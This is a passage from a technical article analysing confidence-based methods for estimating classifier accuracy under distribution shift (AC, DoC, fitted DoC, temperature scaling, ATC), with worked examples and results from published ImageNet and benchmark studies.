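*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) handles the same problem differently. For ImageNet-Rendition and ImageNet-A, it keeps only the logits of the 200 classes and computes accuracy and calibration from those. Applying the softmax to these logits gives exactly the rescaled probabilities.

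Without rescaling, AC is lower on both source and target, so DoC changes only by the difference between the two reductions. If AC falls by 1 point on the source and 5 points on the target, DoC is 4 points larger than it would be with rescaling, and the unfitted estimate is 4 points lower. I expect the reduction to be larger on the target, since an unfamiliar image probably leads the model to spread its probability over more classes. That would offset part of any overestimate, but Guillory and colleagues don't compare the two versions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

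### The error of unfitted DoC

Rearranging the formula for unfitted DoC shows how it is related to AC:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T = \mathrm{Acc}_S - (\mathrm{AC}_S - \mathrm{AC}_T) = \mathrm{AC}_T - (\mathrm{AC}_S - \mathrm{Acc}_S)$$

The last bracket is the overconfidence gap on the source. Unfitted DoC is therefore AC minus the source gap, or 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 in the running example. Writing $g_S$ and $g_T$ for the gaps on source and target and subtracting the true accuracy from both sides gives the signed error:

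$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T = g_T - g_S$$

At the new hospital this error is 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10. It also equals the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence, 0.25 − 0.15, so unfitted DoC overestimates accuracy exactly when accuracy falls more than confidence does.

AC is right when the target gap is zero, while unfitted DoC is right when the gap is the same on both datasets. If a classifier is 5 points overconfident on every dataset, AC overestimates its accuracy by 5 points and unfitted DoC is right. When the gap differs between the datasets, unfitted DoC can be worse than AC. The table gives some possible cases in percentage points.

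| Source gap | Target gap | Error of AC | Error of unfitted DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +15 | +15 | +10 |
| +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| −4 | +6 | +6 | +10 |
| +10 | +4 | +4 | −6 |

Unfitted DoC has a smaller error than AC only if the two gaps have the same sign and the source gap is less than twice the size of the target gap. AC therefore has the smaller error for a model that is underconfident on source data and overconfident on target data, as in the fourth row.

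The source gap has to be estimated from held-out data, because a network may classify nearly all of its training data correctly, and the gap measured there would be too small. With only 200 labelled held-out X-rays, the estimated gap would have a standard error of 2 to 3 points, which carries over in full to the estimate for every new hospital.

### Correcting each confidence

One can also apply the correction image by image, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022) do in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*. They subtract the source gap from the confidence of each prediction and add it in equal shares to the other classes, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The mean of the corrected confidences is the unfitted DoC estimate.

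Corrected confidences may fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the classifier is 5 points underconfident on the source, a confidence of 0.98 becomes 1.03. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* mentions that clipping to this range may be necessary, but if any values are clipped, the mean no longer exactly equals unfitted DoC.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues also propose a version with a separate gap for each predicted class. They argue that models trained mostly on common classes tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Suppose that at the first hospital 90% of predictions are "healthy", with a gap of +2 points, and 10% are "pneumonia", with a gap of −18 points. The overall gap is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0, so ordinary unfitted DoC makes no correction to AC.

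If 30% of predictions at the new hospital are "pneumonia" and each class's gap stays the same, the overall gap there is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 18 = −4 points. Ordinary unfitted DoC would then estimate accuracy 4 points too low, while the class-specific version would be right. The class-specific version allows for a different mix of predictions, but it still assumes that the gaps don't change between hospitals.

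### When unfitted DoC and AC coincide

Unfitted DoC and AC differ by the source gap, so they give the same estimate when that gap is zero. An analyst can make it zero by choosing a temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on source data, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues do, and then there is no reason to compute both. The usual choice of temperature may leave a small gap.

Unfitted DoC on the original confidences can differ from AC after temperature scaling, because unfitted DoC lowers every confidence by the same amount, while a temperature changes some confidences more than others. For example, if a two-class model gives only the confidences 0.99 and 0.80, a temperature of 2 lowers them to 0.91 and 0.67, which widens the gap between them from 0.19 to 0.24.

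Now suppose 75% of source images have the higher confidence but only 25% of target images do. Scaling increases DoC from 0.095 to 0.121. If the source accuracy is 0.848, the temperature of 2 closes the source gap, and AC after scaling estimates a target accuracy of 0.727. Unfitted DoC on the original confidences gives 0.753. Both methods remove the same source gap, but their estimates differ by 2.6 points, and the analyst can't tell which is better from the source accuracy and average confidence alone.

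### The error of fitted DoC

For fitted DoC, the true accuracy is the source accuracy minus the true drop, and the estimate is the source accuracy minus the predicted drop. The source accuracy cancels, which leaves

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T = (\mathrm{Acc}_S - \mathrm{Acc}_T) - (a + b \cdot \mathrm{DoC})$$

Fitted DoC overestimates accuracy when accuracy falls further than the line predicts for that drop in confidence. In a plot of accuracy drop against DoC, such targets lie above the line. Accuracy at the new hospital drops by 0.25, but the line predicts a drop of 0.225, so the error is +0.025. A line through the origin would need a slope of 0.25 / 0.15, or about 1.67, to predict this drop exactly.

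A slope above one means that accuracy falls further than confidence on the fitting sets. With a slope of 1.5, each point of lost confidence goes with 1.5 points of lost accuracy. The classifier therefore becomes half a point more overconfident for every point of confidence it loses. This follows from writing the error in terms of the two gaps:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T = (g_T - g_S) - \big(a + (b - 1)\cdot \mathrm{DoC}\big)$$

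The first bracket is how much the gap actually grows from source to target, and the second is how much the line predicts it will grow. Unfitted DoC is the special case $a = 0$, $b = 1$, which predicts no growth. In the running example, the gap grows by 10 points, and the line with slope 1.5 predicts growth of 7.5 points.

Some results suggest slopes well above one. In the scatter plots of Elsahar and Gallé, mean confidence drops by up to about 12 points and accuracy by up to about 30. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes missing from their training data. On three of its four datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points, but confidence fell by at most 16. A line through the origin would need a slope of at least 29 / 16, or about 1.8, to predict these drops. Unfitted DoC would overestimate accuracy by at least 13 points on all three datasets.

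The slope can also correct for a confidence scale that is too narrow. If adjusting the confidences halved DoC on every dataset, the fitted slope would double and the predictions would stay the same. This may be why temperature scaling reduced the error in Elsahar and Gallé's sentiment results only slightly, from 2.85 points to 2.67.

However, a steep slope also magnifies misleading changes in confidence. Suppose average confidence rises to 0.91 on a batch of unusual images from the new hospital, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. DoC is then −0.06. Unfitted DoC raises its estimate from 0.80 to 0.86, and fitted DoC with a slope of 1.5 raises it to 0.89. A very large drop in confidence can even make the fitted estimate negative. For example, a DoC of 0.60 would give 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. The largest DoC among the three fitting sets was 0.20, so there is little reason to trust the line at 0.60.

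### What the fit costs

AC needs no labels, and unfitted DoC needs them only for the source data. Fitted DoC also needs labelled fitting sets, and the amount of extra labelling depends on where those sets come from.

In their main experiments, Guillory and colleagues fitted their lines on 11 types of ImageNet corruption, each at five intensities. Using corruptions saved them from labeling new images, but they still had to run every model on all the corrupted versions. Each model has its own line, so a hospital that retrains its classifier has to repeat the fit.

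A line fitted on noise and blur may not hold for a new scanner or a different group of patients. Guillory and colleagues found that fitting did reduce the error on natural shifts in ImageNet. Garg and colleagues object that the relation between such measures and accuracy can vary greatly between kinds of shift, and they found that a line fitted on familiar subtypes still left large errors on new ones. They add that choosing fitting sets with the right relation, even simulated ones, requires knowledge of the coming shift that the analyst may not have before deployment.

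People have to label fitting sets that come from natural shifts, which Elsahar and Gallé call a "non-negligible cost". They tested how many domains their method needs. The error fell as they added domains, and they judged it acceptable from three onwards. Two domains would be enough to fit a line with an intercept, but the line would pass exactly through both points, so the analyst couldn't tell how well it fits.

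Newer methods are meant to reduce this work by sharing information between models. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on measures of shift paired with true accuracies from many models, then adapts it to a new model in a few steps. The adaptation still uses a labelled dataset.

An analyst who needs the accuracy at only one new hospital may find it simpler to label some of that hospital's images. With 300 labelled X-rays, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 points, whatever the kind of shift. Labelling images from three other hospitals to fit a line makes more sense if the analyst expects to use the same classifier at many more hospitals, or on data that keep changing.

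## The 2021 ImageNet study of both estimators

Guillory and colleagues tested AC and both forms of DoC on image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Later papers use DoC as a baseline largely because of this study, but DoC is no longer the best method. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), for instance, combines confidence with a measure of how widely a model's predictions spread over the classes. DoC can also do far worse than it did in the 2021 study. On target datasets that contain only the two rarest classes, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* reports average errors for DoC of about 10 to 52 percentage points, depending on the shift.

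### Models, shifts and rival methods

The study covers twelve models. Nine are standard networks: AlexNet, VGG-19, five ResNets with between 18 and 152 layers, ResNeXt-101 and WideResNet-101. The other three were trained with methods meant to make a network more robust, one with AugMix, one with DeepAugment and one with both. AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) applies random chains of simple operations such as rotation to each training image and blends the results. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with ImageNet-Rendition, passes training images through an image-to-image network and randomly disturbs that network's internal computations.

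The six natural shifts are ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-Rendition and three versions of ImageNet-V2. The ImageNet-V2 versions differ in how consistently human annotators matched the images to their labels. Guillory and colleagues report results on ImageNet-A separately.

They split the corruptions into two groups that have no type in common:

- The noise-and-weather group has eleven types: three kinds of noise, four kinds of weather (frost, fog, snow and brightness) and four digital effects (JPEG compression, pixelation, contrast and elastic distortion).
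- The blur group has eight types: motion, defocus, glass, zoom and Gaussian blur, plus speckle noise, spatter and saturation.

In the main experiments, they fitted each model's regression on the noise-and-weather group and tested it on everything else. They wanted the test shifts to differ from the fitting shifts in type as well as strength, so they tried to keep similar corruptions in the same group. The separation isn't perfect, because speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor, is in the blur group even though it resembles the Gaussian noise in the noise-and-weather group.

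The study tested DoC against several other methods. Most of them compare the source and target using the activations of the network's penultimate layer, which are the numbers the network computes from an image just before the logits.

- Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of these activations on the two datasets.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is, in the version used here, the distance between the two means.
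- A domain discriminator is much like the PAD* of Elsahar and Gallé, but for images. Guillory and colleagues measured its success at telling source from target in two ways, by its AUROC and by the A-proxy distance, which is 0 for a discriminator that guesses and 2 for one that makes no errors.
- Rotation prediction trains a linear model to recognise whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and uses its success on the target.
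- Difference of entropies (DoE) replaces confidence in the DoC formula with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all the classes.

As with fitted DoC, each rival measure has a separate fitted line for each model. Because the fitting procedure is the same, the comparison tests which measure carries the most useful information.

### Results

The table gives the MAE in percentage points, averaged over the twelve models. "No correction" means assuming that the target accuracy equals the source accuracy.

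| Method | Natural shifts | Blur group | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.4 | 32.8 | 86.5 |
| AC | 8.7 | 7.5 | 47.6 |
| Unfitted DoC | 7.2 | 4.3 | 47.4 |
| Fitted DoC | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |
| DoE | 7.5 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| MMD | 10.4 | 4.9 | 73.8 |
| Fréchet distance | 11.3 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Rotation prediction | 11.5 | 9.4 | 66.5 |
| Discriminator, AUROC | 20.7 | 4.2 | 94.0 |
| Discriminator, A-proxy | 33.5 | 5.2 | 110.9 |

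Most of the improvement on natural shifts comes from AC alone, which removes more than 14 of the 23.4 points of error without using any labels. Subtracting the source gap, which turns AC into unfitted DoC, removes another point or two, and fitting a line removes 2.2 more.

The paper gives two figures for the error of AC on natural shifts, 9.2 in the main text and 8.7 in the supplement's table. The 9.2 may be a copying error, because the table has the same figure for AC on the noise-and-weather corruptions. The paper's headline claim that fitted DoC reduces the error by 46% is correct if the error of AC is 9.2, but the reduction is 43% if it is 8.7.

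### Differences between the natural datasets

The errors behind these averages varied widely by dataset. AC was off by less than 5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and on the "Top" version of ImageNet-V2, which contains the images that annotators matched to their labels most consistently. It did far worse on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition. Fitted DoC roughly halved the error on each of the six datasets, but its error on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition was still larger than AC's error on any of the other four.

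Guillory and colleagues point out that these two datasets are the only ones that don't consist entirely of photographs. They are also among the more severe shifts. Of the six natural datasets, three are versions of ImageNet-V2 and a fourth consists of ordinary video frames, so the average error of 5.0 points mostly reflects new photographs of familiar things. The error is likely to be larger for a shift as great as the one from photographs to sketches.

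The small error on ImageNet-Vid-Robust also calls for some caution, because the test set may be small. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used a version with one main frame per video, which has only 1,109 images. If Guillory and colleagues used the same version, the measured accuracy would have a 95% margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points.

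### Nearly every estimate was too high

In the supplement, Guillory and colleagues plot the actual drop in accuracy against the predicted drop for every model and natural shift. For the methods based on confidence, accuracy fell further than predicted at nearly all points, and the errors tended to grow with the size of the drop.

Because nearly all the errors have the same sign, the MAE is close to the size of the average signed error. AC therefore overestimated accuracy by about 9 points on average, and fitted DoC by about 5 points. If fitted DoC estimated 75% accuracy on a similar shift, the true accuracy would be much more likely to be 70% than 80%.

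Fitting reduced this bias but did not remove it. The fitted lines corrected for the growth in overconfidence under shift only by as much as overconfidence had grown on noise, weather and digital effects.

### Why the rival distances failed on natural shifts

On the blur group, every method except rotation prediction beat AC, and Fréchet distance did as well as fitted DoC. On natural shifts, however, Fréchet distance, MMD, rotation prediction and both discriminator measures all did worse than AC, even though they were fitted on labelled corruptions and AC used no labels. Guillory and colleagues conclude that a comparison on corruptions alone would have hidden DoC's advantage.

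The discriminator with the A-proxy distance did worse than making no correction, with an error of 33.5 points against 23.4. How easily a discriminator can separate sketches from photographs doesn't determine how many sketches the classifier gets wrong, as with the domain tags in Elsahar and Gallé's experiment. Without the tags, PAD* did best on product reviews, but there the fitting sets and targets had the same kind of shift. Guillory and colleagues fitted their lines on corruptions such as fog, and the relation may not hold for sketches.

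Across all models and natural shifts combined, the discriminator measures had the second-highest correlation with the true drop in accuracy, after the confidence-based methods, but they made the worst predictions. A correlation is computed using the true accuracies on the target, and a high one shows only that some line would fit those points well. An analyst without those accuracies has to use a line fitted to other data, which may not fit the target.

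Fréchet distance and MMD had the opposite problem. Their correlations were low across all models but much higher within a single model, ResNet-18, probably because the scale of activations differs between networks. These differences don't make the predictions worse, since each model has its own line, and both measures predicted accuracy under natural shifts better than the discriminators did.

DoE did better than any of the distances on natural shifts, but its error was 50% larger than fitted DoC's. Entropy uses all 1,000 probabilities, while confidence uses only the largest, so the extra information seems to have made the predictions worse. Even unfitted DoC, which needs no labelled corruptions, was slightly more accurate than DoE on natural shifts.

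### Comparison with an ensemble

A deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks, is another way to get better confidence scores. Earlier research had found ensembles to be the most reliable method under distribution shift. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues also observed that an ensemble's calibration error stayed nearly constant on ImageNet-C as the corruptions became stronger, even though the ensemble made more mistakes. These findings suggest that AC should work well for an ensemble.

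Guillory and colleagues built an ensemble from their five ResNets, although ensembles more often combine copies of one architecture trained from different random starts. DoC predicted the accuracy of a single ResNet-101 better than the ensemble's confidence predicted the ensemble's accuracy, on both natural shifts and corruptions. Applying DoC to the ensemble also improved the estimates of its accuracy.

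DoC has some advantage in this comparison because it uses labels and the ensemble's average confidence does not. For an analyst who has those labels, however, DoC takes less computation than running five networks on every image. An ensemble may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as higher accuracy.

### ImageNet-A: images chosen because a model got them wrong

All the methods failed on ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded every photograph that the networks classified correctly on any crop, or for which either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They limited how often the same confusion could occur, to keep the errors varied,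 and then picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, 8,925 remained after the networks' filtering and 80 ended up in the dataset.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people still recognise about 90% of the images in ImageNet-A, and ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal photographs of the same classes. The five ResNets' accuracy on ImageNet-A ranges from 1.2% to 6.1%. AC was 47.6 points too high on average, so the models' average confidence must have been roughly 50%, which is much lower than usual but still far above their accuracy.

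Selecting images in this way breaks the link between confidence and accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 images with confidence 0.6 and gets 600 right. Removing those 600 leaves 400 images that still have a confidence of 0.6, so AC estimates an accuracy of 60%, but the true accuracy is zero. In the notation used earlier, $a(s)$ is zero at every level of confidence, so the error of AC equals the average confidence.

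The 15% rule makes this worse because it selects for confident mistakes. If a wrong prediction has a confidence of 0.9, the correct class gets at most 0.1, so the image always passes. At a confidence of 0.4, the correct class may get 0.3, and the image is then discarded.

Most of the twelve models were not used to select the images, but they misclassify mostly the same ones. The effect depends on the model's accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images do little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point of ordinary accuracy adds at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The error of 47.6 points therefore comes from testing AC on models close to, or weaker than, the ones that selected the images, and is not a fixed property of the dataset.

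Unfitted DoC barely improved on AC, with an error of 47.4 points. At accuracies this low, both methods must be overestimating, so their errors differ by the average source gap, which was only 0.2 points for these 200 classes. Fitted DoC was the only method to do noticeably better than AC, with an error of 38.9 points. The A-proxy distance had an average error of 110.9 points, which is possible only because its straight-line fit can give estimates outside the range of 0% to 100%.

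When Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines on natural shifts instead of corruptions, the error fell to 29.3 points for fitted DoC and 37.1 for DoE. The other measures also improved but remained worse than AC. Even an error of 29.3 points is far too large for practical use, since it means estimating an accuracy of around 33% for a model that gets about 4% right.

A hospital could unintentionally create the same problem by testing a new classifier on X-rays that an older version misclassified. If the two versions make similar mistakes, the new one's confidence on those X-rays will be a poor guide to its accuracy.

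### Does a line fitted on one kind of shift work on another?

The supplement reports results for lines fitted on each of the three groups of shifts. The next table shows the MAE of fitted DoC in each case, with AC and unfitted DoC for comparison.

| | Noise-and-weather group | Blur group | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on noise and weather | – | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |
| Fitted on blur | 3.2 | – | 6.6 | 43.2 |
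| Fitted on natural shifts | 7.0 | 9.6 | – | 29.3 |
| Unfitted DoC | 5.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| AC | 9.2 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |

Lines fitted on one group of corruptions worked well on the other. They also helped on natural shifts, but how much depended on which group they were fitted on. The main result, an error of 5.0 points, came from fitting on the noise-and-weather group. Fitting on the blur group gave an error of 6.6 points, only 0.6 points lower than unfitted DoC.

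Lines fitted to DoC on natural shifts predicted accuracy on corruptions poorly, with errors of 7.0 and 9.6 points, compared with 5.8 and 4.3 for unfitted DoC. On the blur group, even AC did better than the fitted lines. Fréchet distance, fitted the same way, did better than fitted DoC, with errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points. The advantage of fitted DoC therefore applies when the line is fitted on corruptions and used to predict accuracy on natural shifts, but not to every combination of shifts.

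The ImageNet-A results give a rough estimate of the fitted lines' slopes. The models lost 86.5 points of accuracy there on average, and unfitted DoC overestimated their accuracy by 47.4 points, so average confidence must have fallen by 39.1 points. The lines fitted on noise and weather overestimated accuracy by 38.9 points, so they predicted a drop of 47.6 points, or about 1.2 points of accuracy for each point of confidence. The same calculation gives a slope of about 1.1 for the lines fitted on blur and 1.5 for those fitted on natural shifts. These figures are averages over the models and ignore any intercept. Predicting the true drop on ImageNet-A would have required a slope of 2.2.

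These slopes explain the pattern in the table. On natural shifts, accuracy falls by about 1.5 points for each point that confidence falls, so a line with a slope of 1.1 or 1.2 predicts too small a drop and overestimates accuracy. On corruptions, a line with a slope of 1.5 predicts too large a drop. For example, if a blur lowers confidence by 28 points and accuracy by 33, a slope of 1.5 predicts a drop of 42 points, so the estimate is 9 points too low.

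If that is the explanation, the two failures are not equally dangerous. A hospital that fits its line on artificial noise will tend to overestimate the classifier's accuracy at a new site, while one that fits it on data from other hospitals will tend to underestimate accuracy on images from a noisy scanner.

Other studies disagree about how well robustness to corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-V2, after accounting for each model's ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on artificial blur did correspond to results on real blur. Both findings concern accuracy, not confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about DoC. They suggest choosing corruptions that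 resemble the expected change instead of averaging over every kind available.

The study does not fit lines on some natural shifts and test them on others. Such a test would have been weak, because the study has only six natural datasets and three of them are versions of ImageNet-V2. Still, this is the case that matters most to a hospital with labelled data from several other hospitals.

### Failures on blur and with AugMix

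Fitted DoC, with lines from the noise-and-weather group, had a smaller error than AC on six of the eight corruptions in the blur group and a larger error on the other two, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. Guillory and colleagues note that both are forms of blur and call for further study, but don't suggest a cause.

The slopes suggest a possible explanation. If accuracy in this group falls by only about 1.1 points for each one-point drop in confidence, a line with a slope of 1.2 slightly overestimates the drop in accuracy. That could make the estimate worse where AC was already close to the true accuracy. But fitted DoC did improve on AC for motion, glass and zoom blur, so blur in general can't be the whole explanation.

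The second failure depends on the training method. On natural shifts, fitted DoC beat AC for all twelve models except the one that combines AugMix with DeepAugment. The improvement was also much smaller for AugMix alone than for the standard networks. Guillory and colleagues think this is because these models were trained on artificially distorted images. The source images used to compute DoC lacked those distortions, so the measured differences in confidence are probably inaccurate. They add that fitting on corruptions may do harm when a model has been designed to withstand them.

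But the models had not seen the corruptions in the fitting sets. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left noise, blur, contrast and brightness out of AugMix so that its training operations would not overlap with ImageNet-C. More likely, AugMix changes how a model's confidence responds to corruptions in general. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix lowered calibration error, measured as the root mean square difference between confidence and accuracy, from 23.0% to 8.5%, averaged over four architectures. The overconfidence gap can never be larger than this error. On ImageNet-C, the same measure hardly changed as the corruptions became more severe.

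If the overconfidence gap barely grows on the fitting sets, the fitted slope is close to one and fitted DoC is almost the same as unfitted DoC. It then does not correct for a gap that grows on sketches or renditions. The fitting sets were also easier for the combined model. Its accuracy fell by 20 points on corruptions, compared with an average of 33 for all twelve models. On natural shifts, it fell by 20 points, compared with an average of 23.

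This would explain why fitting brought so little, but not why the combined model did worse with fitted DoC than with AC. That could happen if the fitted estimate was even higher than an AC estimate that was already too high. The fitted estimate is higher than AC if the model is underconfident on source data, so that subtracting the source gap raises the estimate, or if the fitted slope is below one. An analyst can check for both before using the fitted line, because the source gap and the slope depend only on labeled data.

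## Tests on other datasets and after temperature scaling

Guillory and colleagues tested the estimators only on ImageNet classifiers. A year later, Garg and colleagues compared AC and unfitted DoC on thirteen source datasets, including product reviews, satellite images and microscope images of cells. They left fitted DoC out of the main comparison because they assumed the analyst has no labelled data from any shifted distribution. They computed every estimate before and after temperature scaling. The scaling mattered more than the choice between AC and DoC.

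### The benchmark

For most image datasets, the main results come from a DenseNet-121, and Garg and colleagues repeated the tests with a ResNet. For text they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They trained each model four times with different random seeds and averaged the errors. They fitted the temperature on the same held-out source data they used to measure source accuracy.

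The number and kind of target datasets depended on the source:

- For ImageNet, there were four natural targets (three versions of ImageNet-V2, and ImageNet-Sketch) and 95 corrupted ones, from 19 types of corruption at five strengths.
- For CIFAR-10, there were 95 corrupted targets and one newly collected test set.
- For FMoW, the models learned from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2012. The twelve targets were later images, taken together and split by region.
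- For Amazon reviews, the task was to predict the star rating. The two targets had reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews.
- For each of the four BREEDS tasks, there were 99 targets with familiar subtypes and 99 with subtypes missing from the training data.

The paper proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source inputs above it equals the source accuracy. ATC then estimates the target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same threshold. For the X-ray classifier in the running example, 80% of images from the first hospital would lie above the threshold. If only 60% of images from the new hospital do, the estimated accuracy there is 60%.

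The table shows a selection of the results, as MAE in percentage points.

| Source and shift | AC before scaling | AC after | Unfitted DoC before | Unfitted DoC after | ATC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural | 18.1 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| FMoW, later years | 33.5 | 12.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
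| Amazon, new reviewers | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Entity-13, unseen subtypes | 38.3 | 21.6 | 32.4 | 21.2 | 10.3 |
| Entity-30, unseen subtypes | 44.0 | 26.3 | 36.8 | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| Living-17, unseen subtypes | 35.7 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subtypes | 41.7 | 29.9 | 35.1 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

The full table has twenty combinations of source and shift. Temperature scaling reduced AC's error in all twenty and DoC's in nineteen. ATC had a smaller error than either in every combination, even when Garg and colleagues scaled the confidences for AC and DoC but not for ATC.

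The importance re-weighting baseline recomputes the source error after giving more weight to source inputs whose confidence is common on the target. After scaling, DoC had a smaller error than this method in fifteen of the twenty cases. Another baseline, generalized disagreement equality, trains a second copy of the model and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which the two copies disagree. DoC had a smaller error than this method in nine cases, including Amazon reviews, where the disagreement method was off by 17.9 points. That large error may be because the two copies, which start from the same pretrained language model, make many of the same mistakes.

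The paper doesn't list how far accuracy fell on each kind of target. DoC's error of 2.3 points on Amazon reviews may therefore be small only because accuracy hardly changed, in which case the source accuracy would have been a good estimate too.

### The difference between AC and DoC

The signed errors of AC and unfitted DoC differ by the source gap, which does not depend on the target. If a classifier is overconfident on source data and DoC overestimates its accuracy on every target, the difference in MAE also equals the source gap, so it should be the same for any group of targets. If DoC underestimates accuracy on some targets, the difference in MAE is smaller than the source gap.

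Garg and colleagues' results allow a check, because seven of their source datasets have two groups of targets. The next table gives the mean absolute error of AC minus that of DoC, before temperature scaling.

| Source | Milder group of targets | Difference | Harder group of targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | 2.63 | Corruptions | 2.63 |
| Nonliving-26 | Familiar subtypes | 6.53 | Unseen subtypes | 6.53 |
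| Entity-13 | Familiar subtypes | 5.89 | Unseen subtypes | 5.90 |
| Entity-30 | Familiar subtypes | 7.19 | Unseen subtypes | 7.20 |
| Living-17 | Familiar subtypes | 3.89 | Unseen subtypes | 3.94 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Natural | 6.90 | Corruptions | 7.42 |
| ImageNet | Natural | 10.00 | Corruptions | 11.07 |

In the first five rows, the differences are nearly identical, although the errors differ by up to 17 points between the two groups. MAE ignores the sign of each error, but this pattern strongly suggests that DoC overestimated accuracy on almost all of those targets. On the natural ImageNet targets, the difference is about a point smaller than on corruptions, so a few DoC estimates there were probably too low.

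Temperature scaling removes most of the source gap, so AC and DoC should nearly agree afterwards. Their errors were within one point of each other in seventeen of the twenty cases. The exceptions were CIFAR-100, FMoW and RxRx1 (microscope images of cells).

On CIFAR-100, after temperature scaling, AC was off by 13.1 points and DoC by 10.1. The two estimates differ by the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the source data, so a gap of at least 3 points must have remained after scaling. The usual way of choosing the temperature doesn't rule this out.

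On FMoW, AC's error after scaling was 12.8 points, with a standard deviation of 12.1 over only four training runs. Errors of about 5.9 points in three runs and about 33.7 in the fourth would produce these figures. Since 33.7 is almost exactly AC's error without scaling, the search for a temperature may have failed in one run. With a ResNet-50, AC's error on FMoW fell from 34.6 to 5.0 points, with little variation between runs, so the 12.8 is probably due more to one failed fit than to the satellite images.

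After scaling, AC did better than DoC only on RxRx1, with an error of 4.8 points against 6.0. Subtracting the remaining source gap made the estimates worse there, as it does when a model is slightly underconfident on source data but overconfident on the target.

### Why scaling also helps DoC

Temperature scaling reduced unfitted DoC's error on ImageNet corruptions from 13.6 to 7.9 points. Unfitted DoC already corrects for the source gap, so this improvement must have another cause. Scaling doesn't change source or target accuracy, so the measured drop in confidence must have grown, by at least 5.6 points on average if the original estimates were all too high.

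A very overconfident network gives most of its predictions a confidence close to 1 on both the source and the target, so its average confidence can fall only slightly between them. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.999 on a typical source image and 0.990 on a typical target image, a difference of 0.9 points. A temperature of 3 changes these confidences to 0.909 and 0.822, a difference of 8.7 points. The logits already contained this information, but the softmax function had compressed it into a small range near 1.

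With labelled source data, it is therefore better to remove the source gap by temperature scaling than by subtracting it. Both methods remove the gap at least approximately, but AC after scaling had a smaller error than DoC before scaling in nineteen of the twenty cases. The exception was FMoW, where one run apparently failed. After scaling, the choice between AC and unfitted DoC usually changes the error by less than a point.

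### BREEDS: subtypes the classifier has never seen

AC and DoC did worst on the unseen subtypes of BREEDS, where they were off by 21 to 30 points even after temperature scaling. The models were trained from scratch on these tasks because a model pretrained on ImageNet would already have seen the subtypes that were meant to be new.

The BREEDS results also show how much of the error comes from new subtypes, because Garg and colleagues applied the same corruptions and natural shifts to familiar and unseen subtypes. After scaling, DoC's error was 10.1 to 15.6 points on familiar subtypes. On unseen ones it was larger by 11 points on Entity-13, 12 on Entity-30, 14 on Nonliving-26 and 16 on Living-17. A classifier that has learned "dog" from some breeds misclassifies many dogs of other breeds, but its confidence doesn't fall enough to match. ATC's error also roughly doubled or more on unseen subtypes,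 so counting confidences above a threshold reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

These targets also provided a test of fitted DoC. Garg and colleagues fitted a line that predicts accuracy from DoC on corruptions and natural shifts with familiar subtypes, and then used it on unseen ones. Unlike Guillory and colleagues, who used least squares, they chose a method based on medians, so that a few unusual datasets would not tilt the line. On Living-17, the fit reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC, which needed no fitting sets, was off by 10.2. The appendix has the results for all four tasks, with slightly different figures for Living-17:

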